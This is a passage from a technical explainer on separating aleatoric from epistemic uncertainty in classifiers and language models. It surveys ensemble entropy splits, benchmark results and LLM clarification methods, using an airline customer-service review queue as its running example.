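*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) instead lists unclear goals in a prompt as a source of epistemic uncertainty, so under its labels the same rule would send the cancellation to review. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) objects that ambiguity fits the two categories badly because clarification can reduce it. It treats missing knowledge and ambiguous input as separate sources of uncertainty, since a system should look something up or decline to answer when it lacks knowledge, but ask the user when the input is ambiguous.

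Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the terms in yet another sense. They trained a language model to state its confidence in its answers to factual questions, and had a language model judge sort the wrong answers. They instructed the judge to label an error epistemic if the reasoning was assertive and showed no doubt, and aleatoric if the model hedged or admitted ignorance. One error labeled aleatoric concerns the year Spanish Town became Jamaica's capital. The model wrote that it was not sure the town had ever been the capital, and guessed 1704 with 5% confidence. Someone with an encyclopedia could have looked up the reference answer, 1534.

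After training, the share of errors that were epistemic in this sense fell from 92.4% to 34.9%. Accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, so the model lacked nearly as much knowledge as before but flagged the gaps far more often. This is an improvement, because a system can act on those flags. But a rule to review only cases labeled epistemic would skip the questions that the model had flagged as beyond its knowledge, many of which an expert could answer. A developer also couldn't apply the rule in advance, because the judge sorts only answers already known to be wrong.

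### Uncertainty that a particular reviewer can remove

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* avoids the dispute over labels by starting from the decision to be made. If uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action, its reducible part is the expected fall in that loss when new data arrive. Calculating this fall requires a loss function, a method of learning from data and a policy for choosing which data to collect. Changing any of these can change the result, and the expected loss can even rise. The paper also recommends asking what a limited amount of new data would achieve, because an exact split into reducible and irreducible parts requires infinite data.

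The same approach works for people. *Reviewer-reducible uncertainty* is the part of the uncertainty that the particular person asked could remove. In terms of loss, it is the gain from review before subtracting the cost of asking:

R(x, person) = L_model(x) − L_person(x)

For the fare question, R is 0.35 if the system asks an agent who knows the fares. It is probably zero or negative if the system asks the passenger, who wrote in because they did not know. For the cancellation, R is 0.45 if the system asks the customer and zero if it asks the agent. For the standby seat, R is zero today no matter whom the system asks.

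| Source of uncertainty | Example | Who could reduce it | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or incomplete request | "Please cancel my flight" from a customer with two bookings | The author of the request | A colleague who reads the same words |
| Rule or fact that the model never learned | Change rules for a new fare class | An expert in the subject | Asking the passenger |
| Fact missing from the input | Whether a mark on a photographed part is dust or an impurity | Someone with records or a further test | More photographs from the same angle |
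| Too few examples, or too simple a model | Messages in a language that is rare in the training data | Whoever collects the training data or chooses the model | More messages in the common languages |
| Outcome that is still open | A standby seat on tomorrow's flight | Nobody at present | Any review today |

Several people may be able to help with the same message. An agent who speaks the rare language can answer today's message, while new training data would improve the answers to later ones. But someone expected to help may be unable to. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users sometimes do not know the missing detail themselves, in which case a follow-up question only delays the answer.

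Uncertainty that a further test could remove is aleatoric by most definitions. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty, notes that in practice measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. For a model, this has a drawback, which *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates with two classes that overlap on one feature and separate when a second is added. Aleatoric uncertainty falls, but epistemic uncertainty rises because the same number of examples now leaves more of the feature space empty. An inspector who picks up a single part and turns it over avoids most of this problem, since nobody has to retrain a model to judge that part.

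A prediction can be widely spread even when no reviewer could improve it much. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the example of asking a model to name an animal that lives in the desert. The model may divide its probability among camels, scorpions and lizards, all of which are correct answers. The entropy is high while L_model is close to zero, so R cannot be much above zero for any reviewer.

### When experts disagree

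Suppose an airline refunds tickets in "exceptional circumstances", and a passenger missed a flight because of a train strike. Given the same facts, 60% of the airline's experienced agents would refund the ticket and 40% would refuse. The usual labels are little help because papers apply them differently to this kind of disagreement. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* counts human judges' different backgrounds as a source of epistemic uncertainty, whereas Kirchhof and colleagues describe predicting noise among human annotators as an aleatoric task.

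Asking more agents would give a more precise estimate of the split. With 10 agents, the standard error of the estimated share is about 15 percentage points, and with 100 agents it is about 5. But the next agent would still have a 40% chance of refusing. Another opinion can help when experts disagree about a fact, because they can pool what each noticed and some of their mistakes will cancel out. The airline's agents, however, agree about the facts and disagree about what the rule should cover.

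A supervisor with authority over refunds can settle what to do. The supervisor may interpret "exceptional circumstances" no better than the agents do, but the decision becomes the airline's rule, and the system can apply it to every later message about a train strike. An agent without that authority would only add one more opinion to the 60% or the 40%, so if the system sends such a message to whichever agent is free, the refund depends on who is on shift.

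### What the two terms are still good for

Sale and colleagues (2026), as described by Alamri and colleagues, deny that these conflicts count against the distinction. They argue that "reducible" is always relative to a stated modelling setup, which specifies whether the data, the features or the type of model may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another. They attribute the distinction's alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks.

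This works well for the straight line, where the 0.09 is aleatoric if the model has to stay a line and epistemic if it may become a curve. The learner with two remaining possibilities is a harder case, because Kirchhof and colleagues held the inputs, outputs and model type fixed and the definitions still gave opposite answers. A defender of the distinction would have to reject at least one of the measures.

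Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms are still useful in model training, particularly for choosing which examples to label in active learning, and for quickly conveying the intention behind a method. They ask people who use the terms to state exactly what they mean by them and what the estimate is for. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a version of their argument on ICLR Blogposts, suggests starting from the task or the source of the uncertainty, partly because the usual estimates of the two kinds can be almost perfectly correlated in practice.

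An airline deciding whether to label another 10,000 messages can use "epistemic" in its usual sense, to mean uncertainty that more labeled messages would remove. To run a review queue, it also has to specify who could resolve the uncertainty. For example, it could call uncertainty about a message epistemic if an agent with the current fare rules could answer the message. The airline can test this definition by giving agents a sample of the messages classified this way and counting how many they get right.

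## Splitting uncertainty by disagreement among models, and tests of the split

The airline needs an epistemic score for every message before an agent reads it. Most methods compute this score by measuring how much the predictions of several models differ.

### Entropy of the average, average of the entropies

The standard calculation has four steps:

1. Obtain several models that fit the training data about equally well. Such a group is an *ensemble*.
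2. Average the models' predicted probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
3. Compute the entropy of each model's own prediction and average these entropies. This is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the doubt that would remain, on average, if one of the models were known to be correct.
4. Subtract the aleatoric estimate from the total. The remainder is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

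In symbols:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

Here M is the number of models, pₘ is the prediction of model m, and p̄ is the average prediction. The last term, I, is the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the correct model. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

Ten models can average 50% in many ways:

| Predictions of the ten models | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
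|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five at 95%, five at 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Five at 65%, five at 35% | 1 bit | 0.93 bits | 0.07 bits |

A queue sorted by total entropy would rank these three messages equally. The top row could be a question about a standby seat with well-known odds. The middle row could be about a new fare class, where some models apply one rule and the rest apply another. The bottom row could be about a standby seat on a new route, where half the models predict that most passengers get on and half predict that most don't. In the bottom row, learning which half was right would cut the chance of a wrong answer from 50% to 35%, even though the epistemic estimate is close to zero.

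Houlsby and colleagues proposed the split in 2011 for active learning, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2023). In that setting, mutual information measures how much a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters.

The same split works with variance in place of entropy, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers that version. For a yes-or-no outcome with averaged probability p, the total is p(1 − p). The aleatoric part is the average of the same product computed from each model's own probability, and the epistemic part is the variance of those probabilities. For the middle row of the table, the total of 0.25 splits into about 0.05 aleatoric and 0.20 epistemic.

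When the prediction is a number, each model can output an expected value and a variance for the noise around it. Suppose three models predict that a flight will be 20, 30 and 40 minutes late, each with a noise variance of 100. The average noise variance, 100, is the aleatoric estimate. The variance of the three predictions, about 67, is the epistemic estimate. Kendall and Gal extended this method to classification by applying it to the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

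### Where the models come from

A *deep ensemble* consists of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Training each network takes a lot of computation, so most ensembles have only five to ten members. *Monte Carlo dropout* takes less because it uses a single network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units for each prediction, so 50 runs give 50 slightly different answers. A related method, Flipout, learns a range for each weight and draws new weights from it for every run. A *Laplace approximation* also starts from one trained network and samples other weights near the trained ones.

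All of these methods assume that the sampled models are representative of the models that are plausible given the data. Ten networks are a small sample from an enormous set, and Wimmer and colleagues expect small ensembles to systematically miss some plausible models, which especially distorts the epistemic estimate.

The meaning of the disagreement also depends on how the members differ. Researchers who outline organs on medical scans often build an ensemble from cross-validation, in which each model trains on a different part of the data. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) audits such studies and finds that many call the result a deep ensemble. But these models disagree because of differences in their training data as well as their random starts, so their disagreement isn't the same quantity as disagreement in a deep ensemble.

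A mixed signal of this kind can still find errors. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) describes a CT scan in which a network labelled part of a large mass as kidney and so measured the kidney at 416 ml instead of 96 ml. On an MRI scan, the network found only 26 ml of a 69 ml pancreas. The entropy of a single model stayed low on both organs, but disagreement among five cross-validation models flagged both failures.

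### Density and evidential methods

*Density methods* look for unfamiliar inputs without comparing models. A network converts each input into a list of numbers before classifying it. A density method treats the list as a point in space and records where the training examples lie. An input far from all of them gets a high epistemic score. This works only if the network places unfamiliar inputs far from the training examples. If it maps messages about a new fare class to the same region as messages about old ones, the new messages will get a low score.

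*Evidential methods* train one network to output a distribution over possible probabilities. With two outcomes, the distribution can be described by a pair of imaginary counts, one for each outcome. Counts of 1 and 1 describe the coin of unknown bias, and counts of 100 and 100 describe a coin that is almost certainly close to fair. Both give a prediction of 50%, but the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first pair and less than 0.01 bits for the second.

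This approach assumes that training teaches the network to output accurate counts. Bengs and colleagues (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* that the loss functions proposed for such networks don't reward accurate counts. A training label records one outcome and contains no information about how sure the network should have been. According to a theorem by Young, training an ensemble destroys the epistemic signal in its members' disagreement, even when the loss correctly rewards accurate ordinary probabilities.

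### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the entropy split but argue that its terms don't measure what their names suggest. Mutual information is higher for the trick coin than for the coin of unknown bias, so they conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when a set of hypotheses shifts up or down without spreading out, but mutual information changes. It is 0.007 bits for two models at 45% and 55%, and 0.052 bits for two models at 90% and 100%, seven times as much for the same ten-point gap. If every wrong answer is equally bad, the airline would want the first pair to score higher, because only those two models disagree about which answer is more likely. The variance version gives both pairs the same score.

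For the coin of unknown bias, the aleatoric term is 0.72 bits, but the coin's real noise could be anything from zero, if it has two heads, to one bit, if it is fair. Wimmer and colleagues therefore consider the relation between the estimate and the truth unclear. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues defend the term in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) as the best estimate available, because it weights every possible model by its probability. Both positions can be right, since the best available estimate may still be far off for a particular message.

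The two parts also share a limited total. With two outcomes, the total can't exceed one bit, so if the models' own predictions average 0.93 bits of entropy, at most 0.07 bits are left for their disagreement. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the effect with artificial data in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Their two classes hardly overlapped on the left of a plane and overlapped heavily on the right. The epistemic estimate rose beyond the left edge of the training data, as it should, but stayed low beyond the right edge, where the network had no data either.

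The demonstration is a toy example, but *An Isotropic Approach* cites Tomov and colleagues (2025) for the broader result that existing estimators perform almost at random when the data contain substantial noise. Messages that are both unfamiliar and noisy may therefore get low epistemic scores, even when an agent could reduce part of the uncertainty.

### Tests from 2022 to 2024

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) compared several of these methods in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They trained networks on 1,000 points from a wavy curve whose noise grew steadily from x = 0 to x = 10, then tested them between 10 and 15. The noise kept growing there, and the aleatoric estimate from a single ordinary network continued to rise. The ensemble and Flipout gave a constant estimate instead, so their aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar data.

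Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people. On the five photographs the labellers disagreed about most, the aleatoric estimates mostly resembled the spread of the human labels. The epistemic estimates differed considerably between methods, and Flipout's were zero. They judged ensembles the best method overall. De Jong and colleagues later ranked Flipout among the best in their own experiments, perhaps because they set it up differently, so a method's name doesn't reliably indicate how its estimates will behave.

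Wimmer and colleagues lowered the resolution of the images that ensembles of ten networks classified, for example by reducing handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 3 × 3. The aleatoric estimate rose, as expected, but the epistemic estimate stayed very low even as accuracy fell sharply.

In another experiment, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons, which belong to neither class. A Laplace approximation assigned almost all of the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble divided it between both parts. The Laplace approximation also gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble. An airline that set a fixed cutoff for epistemic uncertainty would get a very different review queue after switching methods, even if the new method were no more accurate.

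The largest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), tested nineteen methods, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It measured the *rank correlation* between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if they order the images identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the twelve methods that produce both estimates, the correlations on ImageNet ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, eleven of the twelve reached at least 0.93.

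Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, which makes the ambiguous ones unfamiliar too. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired the epistemic score from a density method with the aleatoric score from an ordinary network. But the density method had been trained on the same kind of corrupted images that the test used as unfamiliar data, and its advantage vanished when the corruptions became slightly stronger.

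### Changing one uncertainty at a time

de Jong and colleagues object that a correlation between two estimates doesn't prove that the split has failed. If rare messages also tend to be noisy, even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties will rise together. A better test changes one uncertainty, holds the other still and checks whether only the matching estimate moves.

To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained the same networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples. Using less data and shuffling more labels both raise the error rate, so they correlated each uncertainty estimate with the error rate across the versions. The estimate of the uncertainty being varied should have a correlation near 1, and the other should have one near 0.

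The table gives the results for deep ensembles with the entropy split. It shows the correlations without their signs.

| Task and training | Less data: epistemic estimate (should be 1) | Less data: aleatoric estimate (should be 0) | More noise: aleatoric estimate (should be 1) | More noise: epistemic estimate (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
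| Brain signals, from scratch | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, adapted from an ImageNet model | 0.73 | over 0.90 | 0.98 | over 0.90 |

Each estimate responds to its own kind of uncertainty, most weakly in the adapted model. The aleatoric estimate also responds to the amount of data in every row, so it does not measure noise alone. The epistemic estimate does better, and on ImageNet it hardly reacted to noise. De Jong and colleagues think this qualifies Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion that the split fails.

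The ImageNet figure rests on little evidence, though. To save computing time, de Jong and colleagues used three networks, four levels of noise and a single run. A correlation over four points can be close to zero by chance. On the brain signals, where the data were few and noisy, the epistemic estimate was almost perfectly correlated with the noise. A company with a few thousand labelled e-mails may be closer to that case than to ImageNet.

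Most companies adapt an existing model, so the bottom row matters most to them. The networks in that ensemble all started from the same pretrained weights, and their epistemic estimates were tiny. Each estimate, epistemic and aleatoric, also closely tracked the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues also used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may explain part of the correlation they found.

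Alternatives to the entropy split did worse on ImageNet in tests by de Jong and colleagues. One alternative, proposed by Schweighofer and colleagues, measures how much each pair of models disagrees instead of how far each model departs from the average. Its correlation with noise was 0.69. A measure based on the variance between models had a correlation of 0.64, even though variance has better theoretical properties.

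De Jong and colleagues also removed one category from the training data and tested whether the estimates could identify its images. They scored the result by *AUROC*, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate scored 0.70 and the aleatoric estimate 0.69. The removed category is much like the airline's new fare class, so the epistemic estimate should have detected it far better than the aleatoric one. In a 2021 working note, Andreas Kirsch had conjectured that ensemble disagreement is not generally useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs and that its usefulness depends on the model.

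### Comparing the estimates with human disagreement

Researchers often treat disagreement among human labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) measures this disagreement as the entropy of the labellers' votes divided by the largest possible entropy. If ten people choose among eight emotions and divide evenly between two, the score is one third. Mucsányi and colleagues used vote entropy in the same way and found that almost every method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with it. The highest achievable correlation is below 1 because many images have identical votes, but how far below is unknown.

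Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of aleatoric uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues point out that people may disagree about an expression because it is ambiguous or because a key detail is hard to spot. In the second case, a more perceptive observer could resolve the disagreement, so some of the uncertainty treated as aleatoric is epistemic.

Maganti and Gowda tested uncertainty scores on retinal photographs in which two observers had each marked the blood vessels. The observers disagreed on only 5.3% of the pixels, and 91.7% of that disagreement lay within two pixels of a vessel's edge. Mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, was fairly good at finding the disputed pixels, with an AUROC of about 0.81. Within the disputed pixels, however, every uncertainty score was close to guessing at which pixels were errors. A map of uncertainty could therefore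 direct a reviewer to the edges of the vessels, but it would not help the reviewer find the errors there.

Annotator disagreement can't explain most of the weakness near edges and on thin vessels either. When Maganti and Gowda kept only the pixels on which the observers agreed, the scores remained weak there.

*Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the Fazekas score, a grade that doctors give to small areas of damage on brain scans. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was higher near the boundaries between neighbouring grades, where ratings are most likely to vary, but it did not reliably mark errors. Some wrong grades had low uncertainty because the scans looked like typical examples of another grade, and some correct grades had high uncertainty. A review queue of the scans with the highest uncertainty would therefore contain many borderline scans and miss some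 of the clear mistakes.

### Why the estimates mix

One cause is that ensemble members with the same design and training data may all learn the same false rule and agree on the wrong answer. If every past fare with "flex" in its name allowed free changes, ten networks would probably all predict that a new "flex" fare does too. The entropy split would then show almost no epistemic uncertainty, even if the prediction were wrong. The ensemble that started from a single pretrained network is an extreme case, since its members shared most of their learning.

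A model that is too simple or has trained too briefly causes a different error. In a small experiment with two crescent-shaped classes, de Jong and colleagues gave networks less data without lengthening their training. The networks learned overly simple boundaries, and the resulting errors appeared as noise in their uncertainty estimates. This is the same model bias as fitting a straight line to curved data, and it does not make ensemble members disagree when they all share it.

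Training length may also explain why two studies got opposite results. Wimmer and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate fell in three of four comparisons as they added data, while de Jong and colleagues found that it rose in most of their experiments. De Jong and colleagues had trained longer on the smaller data sets to avoid underfitting. Networks trained for a long time on little data tend to become overconfident, which lowers the entropy of each prediction and therefore the aleatoric estimate. The real noise stayed the same in both studies, so the changes in the estimate came from the networks.

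The aleatoric estimate is also unreliable when data is scarce. Three standby passengers on a new route are too few for a network to distinguish a 30% chance of a seat from a 70% chance. Its aleatoric estimate averages over such possibilities, so it changes as the network learns, even if the true odds stay the same. More data will eventually correct the estimate for that route. Until then, a low-priority label of "noise" may only mean that the network has not learned how noisy the outcome is.

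Poor image quality can produce both kinds of uncertainty at once. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) compares programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, and notes that a bad scan contains less information and differs from the scans used in training. If it differs more from one program's training data than from another's, the programs will disagree more. The paper therefore does not label entropy, variance or mutual information as aleatoric or epistemic.

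### Correlated scores and the top of the queue

A rank correlation describes the order of all the cases, but a review queue depends only on which cases rank highest. Suppose the airline scores 10,000 messages by both estimates and the scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution. At a rank correlation of 0.99, the 500 messages with the highest epistemic scores and the 500 with the highest aleatoric scores would share about 445 messages. At 0.78, they would share about 245. Both correlations fall within the range that Mucsányi and colleagues report, so the choice of score changes about a tenth of the queue for some methods and about half for others.

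A correlation cannot show whether the replacement improves the queue. The messages that appear on only one list could be the fare questions that agents can answer, or they could be there because of chance differences in how the networks trained. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these possibilities either, since it measures averages over whole data sets and does not guarantee that the split is right for any single case.

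The more elaborate methods add little when the goal is to find errors of any kind. Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones on ImageNet. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network. Evidential methods did considerably better, but their networks were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the test also counted accuracy. If agents can correct nearly every error they see, the airline has little reason to pay for ten networks.

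The case for the split is stronger when agents can correct only some errors, but the split must then identify those errors. De Jong and colleagues motivate their work with this use, in which a system sends unfamiliar objects to a person and takes a new photograph when the object is hidden. They also warn that people who receive such cases often have information the model lacks, and may do better than a high aleatoric score suggests.

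## How language-model methods separate unclear questions from missing knowledge

Suppose the airline replaces its classifier with a large language model that reads each message and writes the reply. The airline still needs to know whether the model is uncertain because the message is unclear or because the model never learned the relevant rule.

### Why a single language model has no epistemic score

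The ensemble formula measures missing knowledge by how much models disagree, but a company normally runs one language model with one set of weights. Lin and colleagues point out that the mutual-information term is then zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as noise, even when it reflects missing knowledge. If the model gives a 50% chance that an unfamiliar fare allows free changes, the formula returns one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, just as it would for a standby seat.

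Training ten large language models would cost too much for most companies, and many can only reach their model through a service that returns text. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried a cheaper substitute in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They ran one model with five different sets of worked examples in its prompt and treated the results as if they came from five models. They tested this on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of Google queries in which annotators had marked the ambiguous ones. The aleatoric estimate averaged 0.13 for both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions, though it should have been higher for the ambiguous ones.

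Free text can also express the same answer in different words, as in "Changes are free" and "You can switch dates at no cost." Most of the methods below therefore sample several replies, group them by meaning and compute the entropy across the groups, called *semantic entropy*.

### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou and colleagues' own method, *input clarification ensembling*, keeps the model fixed and varies the question:

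1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the input, each of which settles on one reading.
2. The answering model replies to each version several times, which gives a distribution of answers for each.
3. The entropy of the average distribution is the total uncertainty.
4. The average entropy of the separate distributions is the uncertainty that remains after clarification.
5. The total minus this remainder is the disagreement between clarifications, which serves as the estimate of input ambiguity.

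In symbols:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ) + I

K is the number of clarifications, pₖ is the distribution of answers to clarification k, and I is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of clarification. The algebra is the same as for an ensemble, but the terms swap meanings. The disagreement is now between clarifications rather than models, so it is a sign of an unclear question rather than missing knowledge.

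The table applies the formula to four messages, with two equally likely clarifications for each unclear one.

| Message | Answers after clarification | Total | Disagreement between clarifications | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please cancel my flight", two bookings | Always the Rome flight for one reading, always the Oslo flight for the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clear question about an unfamiliar fare | 50% "free", 50% "not free" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
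| "Can I change my ticket?", two tickets | 90% "yes" for one ticket, 90% "no" for the other | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Clear question about a standby seat | 50% "yes", 50% "no" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first two rows, the scores distinguish the cancellation, where all the uncertainty lies between the clarifications, from the fare, where all of it lies within them. But the standby seat gets the same scores as the fare. Hou and colleagues call the uncertainty within clarifications epistemic only by assuming that ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, which they acknowledge departs from the usual definition. High uncertainty within clarifications can therefore mean either that an agent could look up the answer or that nobody could.

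The disagreement term also excludes ambiguity that doesn't change the answer. If a customer with two non-refundable tickets asks "Can I get my money back?", the answer is "no" under both clarifications, so the term is zero. This is useful for a review queue because nobody needs to ask which ticket the customer meant.

### How good the clarifications have to be

On AmbigQA, Hou and colleagues' ambiguity score had an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing, when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answered the clarified questions. Semantic entropy without clarifications reached only 0.55. With the clarifications that human annotators had written for the data set, the ambiguity score's AUROC rose to 0.90. The formula therefore works well if it has the right readings, and most of the difficulty is in finding them. The AmbigQA paper reports that many of the ambiguities only become apparent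 after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so a model that lacks the background knowledge may not notice that a question has two readings.

The method did better on a second data set, whose instructions Hou and colleagues had deliberately made ambiguous. The AUROC was 0.81 with generated clarifications and 0.97 with the correct ones.

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) repeated the AmbigQA test in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, using newer answering models and clarifications from GPT-4o. Input clarification ensembling scored 0.63 with Phi-4 and 0.60 with Llama 4 Maverick. They attribute the weak scores partly to the grouping step, which treats two answers as either identical or completely different, so "You get nothing back" and "You get only the airport tax back" would count as full disagreement.

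Their alternative converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and builds a table of the similarity between each pair of answers. It then divides the table by the number of answers and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) have an entropy of one bit, as before, but two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have only 0.47 bits. With this change, the AUROC on AmbigQA rose to 0.69 for Phi-4 but stayed at 0.60 for Llama 4 Maverick. On the deliberately ambiguous instructions, it rose from about 0.7 to 0.86 for both models.

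Both groups tested whether the disagreement term finds ambiguous questions and whether the total finds wrong answers, but neither tested the remainder on its own. An airline that sent messages with a high remainder to its agents would be relying on a measure that neither group tested.

With few samples, some of the remainder can also be counted as disagreement. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and makes up a different name every time. With two clarifications and ten answers to each, all 20 answers differ. The total is log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits and the remainder is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the calculated disagreement is exactly one bit, the same as for the unclear cancellation. The clarifications made no difference to the answers, but an airline relying on this score would write to the customer when it should have asked an expert.

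### Ambiguity relative to what the model knows

A check for repeatable answers can remove many such inventions. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a method called CircleClar. The answering model first makes several lists of every plausible answer to the question, which are then combined. For each answer on the combined list, the model writes a clarified question to which that answer would be correct. It then answers the clarified question several times, starting afresh each time. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model gives it more often than any other and often enough to pass a threshold.

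Tang and colleagues give the example question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of valid answers the *world ambiguity*, and the number that a model can produce reliably the *model ambiguity*. If a model has learned about only one of the films, its model ambiguity is one, even though the world ambiguity is still two.

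The number of answers that CircleClar keeps determines what the model does next. The model declines to answer if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks for clarification if there are two or more. CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses valid answers or adds invalid ones. On 1,000 AmbigQA questions, CircleClar scored 0.46 with Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.25 for asking that model once for all plausible answers. With the stronger GPT-5.5, the gain was much smaller, from 0.47 to 0.49.

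The rule is risky for the airline. Suppose the airline sells an old Flex fare and a new one, and the model has information about only the old one. When a customer asks "Can I change my Flex ticket?", the model ambiguity is one, so the model answers under the rule, and customers with the new fare may get the wrong information. Tang and colleagues' test would score answering as the correct action, because they derived the right action for each question from the model's own knowledge. The test therefore measures how well a method follows the rule, but gives little evidence of how well the rule serves users. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that the check will miss errors that the model repeats consistently.

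### Bringing back disagreement between models

A model that confidently repeats a false fare rule has low uncertainty however the question is clarified, but a second model may have learned something different. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses a small group of language models of similar size and needs only a few replies from each. Its epistemic score is how much more similar the replies are within each model than across models. If one model always replies "free" and another always replies "not free", sampling either alone would show no uncertainty, but the epistemic score would be high.

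The paper adds this gap to the variation among one model's replies. Across a range of models and long-form writing tasks, the sum predicted errors better than the variation alone. The gap was most useful when a question had nearly one correct answer, plausibly because two models that describe a holiday destination differently may both be right. The paper calls the variation within a model "aleatoric", but a model's replies may also vary because it lacks a fact, so this part still mixes noise with missing knowledge.

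Like the members of an ensemble, different language models can lack the same information. None of them would have seen a fare rule that the airline wrote last week. Lin and colleagues warn of the same problem among AI agents, whose agreement may reflect a shared training history. Low disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a human agent has nothing to add.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, create the different models themselves, as one part of a three-way split. They vary one stage of the process at a time, keep the others fixed and compute semantic entropy over five answers:

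- For *input ambiguity*, another language model rewrites the question in five ways with the same meaning, and the answering model replies to each.
- For *knowledge gaps*, they train five small add-ons to the model with different random seeds, and each of the five adapted models answers the original question.
- For *decoding randomness*, one model answers the original question five times, with some randomness in its choice of words.

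The third category is useful because it may not require a human. For example, one model sometimes gave the wrong voice actor for Gomez in an Addams Family cartoon when it chose words at random. It gave the right one whenever it chose the most likely word at each step, so reducing the randomness would have fixed the error.

Taparia and colleagues tested how well each score predicted wrong answers. On trivia questions, the input score reached an AUROC of 0.76 with Gemma 3 27B, the best result in the study's main comparison, while the knowledge score was at chance (0.50) for both models tested. On school mathematics problems, the knowledge score was at chance for one model and reached only 0.60 for the other. This is probably because the five adapted models share almost all their weights, like the adapted image classifiers that de Jong and colleagues tested.

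The input score can miss ambiguity when rewording a message doesn't change the model's answer. Rewriting "Please cancel my flight" as "I would like my flight cancelled" leaves both bookings possible, but the model might choose the Rome flight every time. The score would then be zero even though the message is ambiguous. The score measures how sensitive the model is to wording, which can predict errors without identifying their cause. Taparia and colleagues also note that the three sources interact and that their scores don't add up to a total.

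### Diagnosing the cause from the answers

Reading a model's conflicting answers can reveal more than counting them. When a language model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, it sometimes answered Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen, and some of its answers mentioned that the office changed hands that July. A reader can see that the model knows the facts and that "in 1920" is too vague.

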